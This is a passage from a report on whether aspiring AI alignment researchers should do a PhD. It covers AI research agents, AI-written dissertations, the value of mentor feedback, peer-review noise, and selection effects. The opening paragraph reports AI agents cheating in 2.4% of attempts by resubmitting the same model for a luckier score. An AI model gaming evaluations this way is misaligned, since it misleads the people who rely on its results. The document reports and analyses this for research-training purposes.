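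People still decided which kinds of misbehaviour mattered and how to measure them. According to the study, agents have nothing to aim at when a failure is new and nobody has built a test for it. The study also found agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. This makes Chu's argument stronger in alignment than in most fields, because the AI doing the research may have the faults the research is meant to fix, and somebody has to be able to tell whether it does.

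In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research tasks that had no score. They took the central questions from two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model learned from. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to rented computers. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

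The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the original authors scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had begun with hypotheses much like the authors' own, then dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents added caveats and kept going, although they needed a different experiment to address the criticisms.

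These are failures of research taste at least as much as of knowledge. The evidence comes from only two papers, though, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one test with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers and newer models.

It would be risky to plan a career around this weakness. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors. The AI reviewers also noticed many of the flaws that the human experts later considered most serious. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts to train agents to produce it. The study could not show whether they can, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

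Sohl-Dickstein's experience fits these results. In June he compared Claude to an enthusiastic graduate student who is very good at carrying out work but lacks research taste. He no longer writes code and rarely reads it. He did not claim that people would keep their advantage in taste for long.

### Learning judgement without doing the work

If AI takes over execution well before judgement, training in research taste becomes more valuable. A research lead who once needed a team to test an idea could use agents to test many more, so each choice of question would matter more. This favours the PhD if, as its defenders say, it is the best place to learn taste. But students have traditionally learned taste by carrying out their own ideas and finding out why they failed, and they might not learn as much from reading an agent's report of the failure.

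Optimists can point out that AI agents will let a student see many more ideas succeed or fail in a year. When someone at Stanford asked whether taste requires long exploration, Sohl-Dickstein said that exploration is valuable but that tools might make it more efficient. He thought young researchers still needed some programming experience, though they no longer had to do every step themselves, and compared this to programmers moving from punch cards to Python. But he said researchers should write their own first drafts, because they work out what they think by writing.

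Many students already leave some of the writing to AI. In *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) studied about 226,000 people who earned science and engineering PhDs at American universities between 2019 and May 2026. They ran a commercial AI detector on every dissertation abstract and checked a sample of full texts to confirm that the abstracts were representative. They found AI writing in 29% of dissertations filed in 2026. A news report on the study, *使用AI撰写论文的博士生不太可能留在学术界* (李, 2026), gives rates of 1.7% for 2023 and 18.8% for 2025, and 36% in mathematics and computer science. Fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations disclosed any use of AI.

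Gross and colleagues argue that students develop skill and taste through slow, hands-on work, and often discover flaws in their reasoning when they write it down. They worry that AI is displacing some of this work, but they measured students' writing rather than their learning. Weinberg (2026) notes in *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations* that a detector cannot show how a student used AI. A student who spends a year on an experiment and then asks a model to tidy the abstract may have missed very little training. Gross and colleagues used an AI model to draft parts of their own paper, then revised the text heavily.

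They also found that, among graduates who had been undergraduates in the United States, those with AI-written abstracts were 17% less likely to enter academia and 16% more likely to enter industry. This is weak evidence that AI harmed their training. Gross suggests that students who already planned to leave academia may have cared less about the dissertation, since future employers were unlikely to judge them by it. A job in industry also doesn't mean failure for an alignment researcher, since many of the leading safety teams are in companies.

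Experiments on simpler tasks give clearer evidence of harm. Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes* (2026) describes three randomised trials by Grace Liu and colleagues with 1,222 adults. In one, 354 people solved twelve fraction problems, some with a chatbot and some without, and then were given three more to solve alone. Those who had used the chatbot did worse on the last three and skipped more of them. The session took about 15 minutes, so the trial shows that people can quickly come to lean on AI, but it is weak evidence of what happens to someone who works with it for five years.

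How people use AI probably matters too. Entrepreneur's *Is ChatGPT Dulling Your Brain?* describes a study of more than 200 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in which those who used AI as a tutor got better test scores than those who had it draft whole essays, though better students may have been more likely to use it as a tutor. aiX Weekly's *AI in Higher Education* (2026), a newsletter, calls handing over some mental work normal and often good, but argues that coding, exploring data and making figures are also ways of thinking, because people build understanding by producing something and revising it. If that is right, Sohl-Dickstein's exception for writing may be too narrow, and a student who never looks closely at the data may lose as much as one who never writes a draft.

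None of these studies measures whether people who learn research with AI agents become better or worse at choosing questions. If learning to choose them well takes slow practice, a PhD may have an advantage over a job, because a student can spend a month doing something by hand just to understand it, and an employer with a deadline may not allow that. But students have deadlines too, and Gross and colleagues think growing competition for places at conferences and in journals pushes them to use AI to keep up, so a student may have to publish less to get that practice.

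## What feedback students and employees get on their research

Practice improves research taste only if researchers find out which of their choices were good. Defenders and critics of the PhD each claim that their preferred route gives newcomers better feedback, but they often mean different kinds of feedback.

Suppose a newcomer wants to build a lie detector for language models, a program that reads a model's internal activity and flags statements the model appears to represent internally as false. Feedback on execution covers whether the experiment is sound, for instance whether some of the test examples were also in the training data. Feedback on promise covers whether the idea is likely to work. Feedback on relevance covers whether a working detector would help alignment, since it might catch the lies of today's models but miss those of a more capable model that deceives people in some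 other way.

A colleague can confirm a comment about execution within days by rerunning the code. A forecast that a proposed detector will fail takes months to check, because somebody has to build the detector. People may never find out whether a judgement about relevance was right.

### A year of weekly verdicts

Gleave and colleagues argue for mentoring mainly on the grounds that an experienced mentor can see at once roughly how promising an idea is, whereas testing it can easily take six months. A student who proposes an idea every week therefore gets a judgment every week, while someone working alone has to wait for the test results. The student also hears the mentor's reasons and gradually learns to predict the judgments.

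In a year of 48 working weeks, someone working alone at this pace finishes two projects and learns two outcomes. A student who meets a mentor every week also gets 48 predictions about how the work will turn out, but the mentor will sometimes be wrong. A simple model, made for this report and not taken from published estimates, gives a rough idea of how much this matters.

Suppose the mentor says only whether an idea will work, and is right with probability p. The student wants to learn which of two kinds of idea succeeds more often. The mentor's mistakes shrink the apparent difference in success rates to 2p − 1 times the true one. If the true rates differ by 20 percentage points and the mentor is right 80% of the time, the student sees a difference of 12 points. The number of examples needed to detect a difference grows roughly with the inverse square of its size, so each verdict is worth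 about (2p − 1)² of a finished test, or 0.36 for this mentor.

| How often the mentor is right | Value of one verdict, in finished tests | A year of weekly verdicts | A verdict every other week | A verdict every three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.64 | 31 | 15 | 2.6 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 17 | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 7.7 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 0.04 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The less frequent schedules also come from Gleave and colleagues, who think most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week and that comments on a Google Doc every three months are unlikely to be enough. In the model, accuracy matters even more than frequency. A mentor who is right 90% of the time and meets the student every other week is worth twice as much as a weekly mentor who is right 70% of the time. A weekly mentor who is right 60% of the time adds about as much as the two projects the student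 would have finished anyway.

Nobody in this debate gives a figure for how often supervisors are right, but a survey of NeurIPS authors offers indirect evidence. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about a third of the time over which was better. If one paper really was better and the co-authors erred independently, each was right about 79% of the time. They were comparing finished papers they knew well, so forecasts about untested ideas are presumably less accurate.

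A mentor also saves the student time. If a quarter of a student's ideas would work and the student tests two a year at random, one succeeds every two years on average. If the student tests only ideas approved by a mentor who is right 80% of the time, 57% of them succeed, which is slightly more than one a year. But about 8% of the ideas that the mentor rejects would also have worked, and a student who drops them never learns that the mentor was wrong.

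The model assumes that the mentor's mistakes are random. But a supervisor who dislikes a whole line of research will be wrong about it every week, and more meetings will just pass on the prejudice. Gleave and colleagues sensibly suggest learning to predict the judgements of several good researchers, including other professors, postdocs and older students. The model also leaves out the mentor's reasons, which can teach a student far more than a yes or no.

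Mentoring matters less when experiments are quick. If a test takes two weeks, someone working alone gets 24 results a year, while feedback from a weekly mentor who is right 80% of the time would be as informative as 17 tests. Gleave and colleagues accept that lacking a mentor may be only a modest disadvantage in mechanistic interpretability. In *AGI safety career advice*, Richard Ngo tells people with little research experience to make finding the best possible mentor their main priority, and those who go without one to choose research with fast feedback loops. In Chen and colleagues' contest, AI agents found training methods that worked in hours rather than months. Where a benchmark already exists, a student with such agents may have less need of a mentor to find out whether an idea works.

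### What critics say about the same meeting

*Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* also describes a student who meets the supervisor about once a week, but considers this too little. Supervisors have many students working on different topics, so they may not be experts in a given student's topic. Students learn whether a project succeeded long after they finish it, when a conference accepts the paper or somebody uses the method. Employees of companies and non-profits typically check in with their managers more often and have a team to learn from.

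These complaints are partly about different kinds of feedback. Frequent check-ins mainly improve execution, because a manager who sees results early can spot a bug before the employee wastes a month on it. They do little to help an employee learn which projects are promising if the manager chose the project. Somebody adopting a method is some evidence of its relevance, which Gleave's weekly verdicts don't cover. Only the complaint about a supervisor's lack of expertise directly challenges the mentoring argument, because that lack could move a student from the top of the table to the bottom.

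Employees get more practice at choosing ideas on some teams than on others. Gleave and colleagues say that companies often set research agendas from the top and that managers are unlikely to let newcomers explore their own ideas. An OpenAI employee with no undergraduate degree replied that they had spent a lot of time on their own research directions, with mentoring from their manager and advice from many other researchers. They called their case quite unusual and warned against generalising from it. Another commenter guessed that five years as a research engineer teaches research skills about as well as most PhDs, or somewhat better.

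PhD students don't always get much practice at developing and evaluating research programmes either. A commenter with a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience said that this usually takes up less than 1% of a student's working time, and that most supervisors are too stressed to do much training. These accounts all come from people who each saw one or two institutions. But even the critical post says that a great mentor matters more than whether the learner is at a university or a company.

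One advantage of a PhD is that a student who works with the same supervisor for several years can see which of the supervisor's forecasts came true and decide how much to trust the next one. Mentors in the MATS fellowship often meet participants weekly, but only for a limited time, as a commenter on Gleave's post pointed out. If a test takes six months, a participant may leave before learning whether the mentor's forecast was right. Fellows can still learn some of this if their mentors keep in touch, and another commenter thought that many mentors would be happy to.

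### How noisy peer review is

Students also get feedback from conference reviewers. Whether a paper is accepted depends heavily on which reviewers it gets. The chairs of NeurIPS tested this in 2014, in an experiment that *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits. They had two independent committees review the same randomly chosen tenth of the submissions. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers, or 26%. If they had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 37.5%.

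The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with many more papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues again chose a tenth of the submissions at random and assigned each to two committees, each with the usual number of reviewers. Neither committee knew about the other, and authors replied to each set of reviews separately. When the first reviews came out, 882 of these papers were still under review. Both committees accepted 99 of them and both rejected 462, while authors withdrew 118. The committees disagreed about the remaining 203, or 23%. Random decisions would have produced 35% disagreement.

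About half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021). Rejections were more consistent. In 2021, a paper rejected by one committee had only a 15% chance of acceptance by the other. Some disagreements were close calls, and the disagreement rate falls from 23% to 16% if decisions that a committee marked as borderline count as agreement with the neighbouring decision. Committees agreed least about which papers were best. They picked 29 and 25 papers for talks and other special recognition, and only three papers were on both lists.

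A student learns something from an acceptance, because a paper accepted by one committee had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a rejected paper. But a student who publishes one or two papers a year gets very few of these signals and could easily learn the wrong lesson from them. In 2021, the two committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though the reviewers within each committee were unanimous. An author who saw only one committee's reviews would have had good reason to think the verdict was clear.

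Agreement between committees also doesn't show that they were right. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) reports how well reviewers' scores in the 2014 experiment predicted later citations. The correlation was 0.22 among rejected papers and 0.05 among accepted ones, though the second figure is probably low partly because accepted papers tend to have similar scores. Citations are also a poor measure of whether a paper helps alignment.

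A student can learn from written comments even if the decision is arbitrary, but the comments also vary between reviewers. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo et al., 2026) used a language model to split the 2021 reviews into separate claims and compare them. It estimated that one reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that a large pool of similar reviewers would raise. Only a third of reviewers' claims also came up in the other committee's reviews. A student who fixes everything the reviewers mention may therefore get a new list of faults from the next conference.

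They also found that the paper under review clearly refuted 18% of the criticisms specific enough to check. The true figure may be lower, because a language model made these judgements from the final versions of the papers, in which authors may already have fixed what the reviewers complained about. Even so, students have to learn which reviewers to ignore, and a supervisor who has read hundreds of reviews can help with that.

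Nobody seems to have repeated the two-committee experiment since 2021, though submissions to NeurIPS grew from 9,122 that year to 30,709 in 2026, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026). In *The Review Lottery* (2026), Huang, an independent researcher, looked for signs that decisions were getting more arbitrary at ICLR, where submissions grew about 24-fold between 2017 and 2025. Huang used the published scores to estimate how much reviewers vary, then simulated two committees for each paper. The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no robust trend over the years. The true ICLR figures may be higher, because the method somewhat underestimated how often the real committees disagreed in the 2021 experiment. Huang calls the main results exploratory.

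Students now also have reason to doubt that a person wrote their reviews. In 2026, ICML let some reviewers use language models to understand papers and polish their writing, and banned others from using them at all. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng et al., 2026) randomly assigned a subset of papers and reviewers to these policies and found almost no effect on which papers were accepted. It did not test whether a second committee would have made the same decisions. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model anyway. Detection software classed only 52% of the reviews written under the ban as human-written, though it often mistakes polished human writing for AI text. Students may therefore sometimes take feedback as expert opinion when it came from a model they could have asked themselves.

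### Research methods and writing

One commenter thought Gleave and colleagues had missed the most important objection to PhDs, which is that many teach bad research. In the commenter's view, students in these programs learn poor methods and faulty reasoning, and some have incentives to commit fraud. They learn to write to sound clever rather than to explain things clearly, and to treat ideas as property to defend against rivals. The commenter granted that many PhDs do not have these problems, but thought almost any other job would be better preparation if the only supervisor available is not good at honest, clear research.

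Gleave agreed with much of this. He said that some labs put publishing above everything else, ignore fraud or hide that nobody can reproduce their results. He advised applicants to read a supervisor's papers closely and ask current students hard questions before accepting an offer. But he disagreed that almost any other job would be better, because a PhD teaches many useful habits even under a mediocre supervisor. Students learn to compare a new method with a simple existing one (a baseline), repeat an experiment from several random starting points (seeds) and report uncertainty with a confidence interval. He said these steps are remarkably often missing from AI safety research by people who have neither done a PhD nor been closely mentored by an experienced researcher.

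These habits matter because a lie detector that is right 74% of the time is less impressive if a far simpler program manages 73%, or if the figure swings between 66% and 80% when the researcher repeats the training. But Gleave's examples are about good execution, so they only partly answer the commenter, who was also worried about honesty and about what people conclude from their results. A student can run five seeds and report the intervals correctly, then leave out the three experiments that didn't work. Learning to use baselines and seeds also doesn't take the five years of a PhD. An employee whose colleagues check experiments carefully could learn to do so in a few months, as Gleave seems to accept when he treats close mentoring as an alternative to a PhD.

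Gleave added that most of the people he had seen work under flawed supervisors became fine researchers, though he acknowledged that universities may have selected people who would have done well anyway. Students also learn from classes, labmates, postdocs and peer review, and in his view part of their job is to decide whom to listen to. That is good advice, but first-year students don't yet know enough to follow it reliably, and few can easily go against the supervisor who will write their recommendation letter.

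The complaint about writing is plausible too. Gleave and colleagues say that students get good at writing conference papers and defending their work. An author who has lost a year to mistaken criticisms may start writing papers to protect them from reviewers, which can make them harder for everyone else to read. In *AGI safety career advice*, Ngo warns newcomers that mathematics or complicated algorithms can hide that a research direction lacks a good central idea. A student who learns to write such papers may become worse at noticing when their own work lacks one.

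### Judging whether a result matters for safety

The argument for a PhD is weakest on relevance, as Gleave and colleagues largely concede. They say that a PhD trains people very well to predict whether a project will work and to get it working, but does very little to help them judge whether the result would matter for safety. The exception is a programme where other students or academics care about alignment. In other programmes, a student might become very good at predicting which lie detectors will work without ever asking whether the dangerous cases involve lies that a detector could recognise.

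Critics say people in companies get better feedback. According to *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, employees immediately hear about the safety problems that arise and the evidence that would persuade decision-makers, while academics often invent a problem, convince themselves it is important and spend years on it. Employees can also put their solutions directly into use. In the lie-detector example, they might learn within weeks that the detector is too slow to run on every conversation or that it keeps flagging fiction, whereas an academic could work for a year without finding out either.

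This feedback is valuable, but it shows only whether a method helps with problems that today's systems have. The failures that most worry alignment researchers may come from more capable future systems. If a company uses the detector and no disaster follows, nobody can tell whether the detector prevented one or whether none would have happened without it. Adoption also doesn't prove that work is relevant to safety, because a company may adopt a method simply because it makes its product better. Ngo hopes that companies will widely adopt methods for supervising powerful models, partly because the same methods could reduce hallucinations, a model's confident false statements. But success against hallucinations would be weak evidence that the methods work against a model that deliberately deceives people.

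Transformer, an online publication about AI, reports in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that access to the most advanced models varies within companies, and that some employees say they have little more than academics do. A job applicant who wants to learn from deployed systems therefore has reason to ask what that particular team can see.

Managers, who may have spent years thinking about how AI could cause harm, can also advise employees on whether their research is relevant. This is a form of mentoring, but nobody can test a manager's claim that a project will reduce the risk from future systems, as they could test a mentor's prediction that an idea will fail. We can't use the mentoring table to estimate the value of a year of such advice, because nobody knows how accurate the manager is. Senior researchers also disagree about which research matters. For example, Ngo thinks newcomers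 overrate cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns what people want by working with them, but Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, defended it in a book.

Gleave and colleagues say that alignment non-profits, including Redwood, Apollo, METR and ARC, have often set their research agenda before a new employee arrives. New staff can start useful work quickly if the agenda is good, and they can learn a great deal by asking why their colleagues chose it. But they get little practice at choosing an agenda themselves, and if the agenda is mistaken, everyone they talk to may share the mistake. Gleave and colleagues add that junior researchers often make up much of the staff at these organisations and may not be able to mentor well.

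People at safety organisations probably get better feedback than most PhD students on whether their research is relevant, because their colleagues discuss this and some of them can see what goes wrong with real systems. The advantage is smaller over students whose labmates work on alignment and regularly talk to people at companies. Both groups rely on informed argument to judge what would prevent a future failure.

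### How students can get better feedback

Most of the remedies Gleave and colleagues suggest are ways for students to meet people who think about safety. They recommend attending safety conferences and workshops, interning at a non-profit or on a company's safety team, and working for a time from one of the AI safety hubs, most of which are in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. An internship probably helps most, since the student can see how a team chooses its projects and what happens to the results. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* similarly warns against universities in places with no active community of safety researchers or AI companies.

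They also suggest reading groups. In one format, a member studies another safety researcher's agenda in depth and opens the meeting by defending it, before the whole group debates it. People can argue freely because the agenda belongs to somebody who isn't in the room. In another format, members bring their own half-formed ideas. The group first makes sure it understands an idea, then tries to fix its problems, and only then criticises the improved version. These meetings give students practice at arguing about relevance, but if every member is a student, perhaps nobody present knows which problems companies face.

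In another exercise, students keep a list of ideas and expand the best into proposals of one or two pages. They ask safety researchers whether success would reduce the risk, and AI researchers outside safety whether the idea is feasible and technically interesting. This separates the kinds of feedback more clearly. The exercise would also suit employees, especially those on teams with a preset agenda, who could write proposals for projects they would have chosen themselves.

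Students and employees often need to ask different people for feedback because few supervisors are equally good at everything. Ngo thinks that most of the best researchers and mentors do not work on alignment, so the best mentor for a newcomer may be outside the field. He advises students to make sure that such a mentor would be excited to supervise alignment-relevant work, because a PhD takes years and AGI may come soon. Supervisors who know alignment well may be getting harder to find. A commenter on Gleave's post, who wanted more academics to take on safety students, said that many of those willing were leaving for industry.

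## Whether doctorates produce research leads or select them

Good mentoring could explain why most people who lead alignment projects have PhDs, but so could how universities choose students. The evidence for the pattern is the impressions of a few people, mainly Shah. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan also wrote that most research leads at AI companies seem to have a PhD, and they recommended the degree partly for its track record. None of them gave a count. Gleave and Shah both did their PhDs at Berkeley, so they may have had many of the same people in mind.

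The pattern would also mean little if contributors had PhDs as often as leads. When Anthropic had 24 technical staff, an employee found that 12 had PhDs: nine in physics, two in philosophy and one in biology. Someone else checked websites and LinkedIn profiles and found that one in eight researchers at Redwood Research had at least started a PhD, as had five of eleven at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. These informal counts are several years old, and neither separates leads from contributors.

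How much more likely people with PhDs are to be research leads depends on how common PhDs are among research staff. Suppose 70% of an organisation's leads have PhDs. If half of all its research staff have one, a person with a PhD is about 2.3 times as likely to be a lead as a person without. If only one in eight has one, they are about 16 times as likely.

None of the 12 people in the Anthropic count did their PhD in machine learning, which also weakens the idea that a PhD teaches people which machine learning questions are worth asking. They may have learned general research habits that carried over, or the company may have wanted people capable of getting a PhD in physics.

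### Leads without PhDs

The main evidence on the other side is the ten research leads without PhDs mentioned in the 2022 guide. The field then had roughly 300 people. If about 30 of them led research, a third of the leads had no PhD, but if about 100 did, the share was only a tenth. The guide's two examples of people who set their own research agendas are Paul Christiano, who has a PhD, and Chris Olah, who has no degree.

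There are probably many more than ten exceptions now. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the technical field had doubled to about 600 people by 2025, though its count misses some organisations. MATS has trained 446 fellows in four years and says that around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, which would be about 45 people. In *MATS alumni impact analysis*, a 2024 survey of 72 former fellows, 80% had no PhD. If that also holds for the founders, about 35 of them have none. This could overstate the number of exceptions, because founders may well be more likely than the average fellow to have a PhD, and someone can start an organisation without being good at choosing research questions.

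### Four explanations for the same pattern

Imagine that a leading programme offers places to two equally promising students. One enrols, and the other takes a job at a safety organisation.

If a PhD trains people to lead research, then of two people who start out equally good at judging projects, the one who enrolls should be better at it six years later. The difference should be larger for students with good supervisors, and people who leave after a year should have gained little.

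If universities mainly pick people who would have become leads anyway, admitted applicants who enrol and those who decline should do about equally well, and both groups should do better than applicants whom every programme rejected. Selection alone can produce a large gap between admitted and rejected applicants. Suppose that 20 of 100 applicants have a 50% chance of becoming leads and the other 80 have a 5% chance, whether or not they do a PhD. If universities admit 20 people, 15 of them from the stronger group, about 39% of those admitted will become leads, compared with 8% of those rejected. The degree would appear to make people five times as likely to lead research, although it has no effect in this example.

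Selection must explain at least some of the link between having a PhD and becoming a research lead, because applicants to top programmes usually need to have published research before they start. Career advisers also treat being able to get in as a sign of talent. 80,000 Hours tells readers that if they could get into a top-ten machine-learning PhD, they would be on track to become a research lead. The 2022 guide says that being able to get into a top programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science is a good sign for theoretical alignment research, though theoretical leads don't need a PhD.

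Students also decide for themselves whether to pursue a PhD. The guide advises people who mainly want to do research to consider one, and people who would rather do engineering not to. If readers follow this advice, most research leads will have PhDs even if the programmes teach them nothing, because the people who wanted to lead were the ones who enrolled.

Employers could also produce the pattern by reserving the research lead role for people with PhDs. The two students would then do equally good work, but only the one with the PhD would get to lead projects. In that case, the pattern should be strongest at organisations that require a PhD, and should weaken if they drop the requirement. Shah saw it even at organisations without that requirement, so formal rules can't be the whole explanation, although managers can still favour PhDs informally. DeepMind did require a PhD for the role, but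 engineers there could still lead a project if they convinced their manager and collaborators that it was worth doing. A count of job titles there would therefore have missed some people who led research without a PhD.

Age probably also explains much of why research leads tend to have PhDs. Someone who finished a PhD in 2021 started it in about 2016, before Anthropic, Redwood Research or MATS existed, when a young person who wanted to do this kind of research had few options outside a university. Gleave and colleagues estimate that training a lead takes five years, so someone who joined a safety organisation straight from university in 2022 would be ready in 2027. The pattern Shah saw is therefore weak evidence about whether direct entry works. If age is the main explanation, PhDs should be less common among leads who entered the field recently, and the student who took the job should be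 leading projects about as soon as the one who enrolled in a PhD.

All four explanations are probably true to some extent, but selection and age give an applicant no reason to enrol. Training does, because it is the only one of the four that makes the applicant's research better. A credential alone may get the applicant a job as a lead, but this does less for alignment, because somebody else would probably have led the project instead.

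### How likely a PhD is to improve research taste

People have put numbers on the training effect, but only as guesses. In the June 2022 question about the causal effect of a PhD, Gavin (username technicalities) thought that whether a PhD improves a student's taste depends entirely on the adviser's taste and availability. Gavin put the chance of improvement at about 70% with a good and available adviser and about 20% without that condition, adding a question mark to both figures.

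The 20% is an average over all students, including those with good advisers, so the two guesses together imply that most students don't have a good adviser. If nobody's taste improves under a poor or absent adviser, the guesses imply that about 29% of students have a good one (0.2 divided by 0.7). If one student in ten improves even under a poor or absent adviser, that share falls to about 17%.

Shah replied in the comments that taste might not depend only on the adviser, since students also get feedback from one another and try lots of ideas to see what happens. He was a bit sceptical that they learn it by reading many papers. He thought a PhD at Berkeley had about a 95% chance of improving taste at least slightly for someone who goes there straight from a bachelor's or master's degree, with or without the condition about the adviser. He wasn't sure how much of this was due to Berkeley,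 since he knew other universities less well. Gavin agreed with the figure for Berkeley and said the original guesses had assumed roughly the top 200 universities in the world, so much of the gap between 20% and 95% came from picturing different programmes.

The probability was also for a weak claim, that a PhD improves taste at all. Most people get better at something they do full-time for five years. Gavin suggested a stricter test, whether a PhD improves taste more than four or more years of independent work fitted around a full-time job, but neither of them gave a probability for that. Even this test is too weak for somebody with an offer from a safety organisation, who would be doing research all day with colleagues to learn from.

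Marius Hobbhahn came closer to making that comparison in his reply to Gavin. Hobbhahn was a PhD student at the time and later co-founded Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He described a PhD as throwing a smart person at a hard problem and seeing what happens. He thought students do come to understand one topic very deeply and learn to keep working on a problem when there is nobody to ask, but that people could learn most of this elsewhere "with less suffering". He usually recommended applying for research jobs in industry instead.

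Hobbhahn and Shah can both be right, because Shah was estimating whether students' taste improves during a PhD, while Hobbhahn was comparing a PhD with other ways to spend the same years. The break-even multiplier depends on Hobbhahn's comparison. But neither man could observe the same person on both routes, so each knew how he and his friends had developed on the route they took and had to imagine the other.

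### Tossing a coin over an offer

Gavin thought an experiment was the obvious way to separate the effect of a doctorate from the selection of people who do one. It would recruit many people who were undecided about a PhD offer and willing to let chance decide. Half would enrol and half would do something else. Because the assignment would be random, the two groups would be similar on average in talent, ambition and age, and any large difference between them years later would come from the route they took.

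Gavin called the idea "slow and daft" and asked readers to think of something better, preferably evidence that already existed. Gavin thought an ethics board would probably approve it because everyone assumes that education is good, but that approval wouldn't make it right. Some participants would give up years of their lives to something that neither they nor anyone who knew them had chosen.

The experiment would also need many participants. Suppose that 30% of people who take jobs become leads within ten years, and that a PhD would raise this to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment would need about 350 people in each group, or 700 undecided people with PhD offers. The whole technical field had about 600 workers in 2025. If a PhD raised the share to 45%, about 160 people in each group would be enough.

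Many participants would also change their minds. If a fifth of those assigned to a PhD took a job instead, and a fifth of the others later enrolled in one, the measured difference would shrink to 60% of the true one, and the experiment would need nearly three times as many people. No one could tell who became a research lead until several years after the students graduated, and on many of the forecasts discussed earlier, advanced AI would arrive before then.

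An experiment that decided by coin flip who did a PhD would at least measure the effect on the people who need the advice, because only undecided people would agree to take part. The result would be much less informative about students who have already found an excellent supervisor, since they would not leave the choice to chance.

A cheaper study could follow people admitted to the same PhD programmes and compare those who enrolled with those who declined. Every year, both groups could predict which of several unfinished projects would succeed. This would show, years before anyone knew who would lead a team, whether the PhD students were becoming better judges of projects. Comparing only admitted people would remove the effect of the university's choice, but not of the student's decision to enrol. The study could only test predictions about whether a project will work, not about whether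 it would reduce the risk from AI.

Researchers could also compare applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one, since the two groups should be nearly equal in ability. But someone who narrowly misses a place at one university often gets a PhD at another, so the comparison would measure the benefit of a better programme. That matters much more to a student choosing between two PhD offers than to one choosing between a PhD and a job.

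### Records of graduates and fellows

*UK Doctoral Graduates' Contribution to Innovation* (Innovation and Research Caucus, 2026) examines the contribution to science and innovation of 347,838 people who completed doctorates at British universities between 2000 and 2020. Records like these can show which graduates go on to publish or patent, but because everyone in them has a PhD, they can't show what the same people would have done without one, however large the dataset. They also cover every discipline, and a patent is weak evidence that someone can choose a good question in alignment.

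MATS fellows more closely resemble the people in this dispute. In *MATS alumni impact analysis*, 40% of respondents had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 40% a master's and 20% a PhD. During or after MATS, 68% of alumni had published alignment research. The most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum, which is a much lower bar than leading a research programme. Of the respondents, 78% said their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS, but only 8% of alumni said MATS had made it much better.

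More recently, MATS reported that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security. This shows that people can enter the field through a fellowship, but not how many of them lead research. Most of the alumni in the 2024 survey had no PhD. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says there is little information even about how many participants in other technical fellowships go on to careers in the field.

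Selection could also explain the success of the fellowship's alumni. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort (MATS, 2026), and a cohort has room for about 120, or one applicant in 18. A programme that selective would have successful alumni even if it taught them nothing. MATS warns that alumni's accounts of how it affected their careers are subjective and "not a controlled estimate". Their success therefore doesn't prove that a fellowship can replace a PhD, just as the number of research leads with PhDs doesn't prove that the degree trained them.

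It would be more informative to check whether fellows with PhDs are more likely to lead research several years later than fellows without PhDs from the same cohort, since all of them passed the same selection. Those with PhDs would usually be older, though, so a fair comparison would have to match people by years of research experience, including the PhD.

MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that safety organisations can't grow faster because they lack senior researchers who can mentor and supervise juniors. This shortage of leads doesn't necessarily mean that fellowships and engineering jobs fail to produce them, because most people who entered through a fellowship are only a few years into their careers, and few of them could be senior yet by any route.

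## What universities and safety organisations reward, and what each makes possible

Someone who has learned to choose good research questions may still work on worse ones to get a paper published or to please an employer. Students and supervisors depend on publications and grants, while people at safety organisations depend on managers and funders. Both groups are also limited in what they can study by the models and computers they can use.

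### Whether academia rewards the wrong problems

The usual argument against academic incentives is that students need papers to get a good job after the PhD, and reviewers reward new methods and measurable results, which are easiest to get on existing systems. On this view, students choose problems they can finish and publish quickly, which may not be the problems that matter for alignment. A commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a forum post in favour of more academic safety research, similarly thought that the need to publish leads people to work on current systems and short subproblems and neglect the core difficulties.

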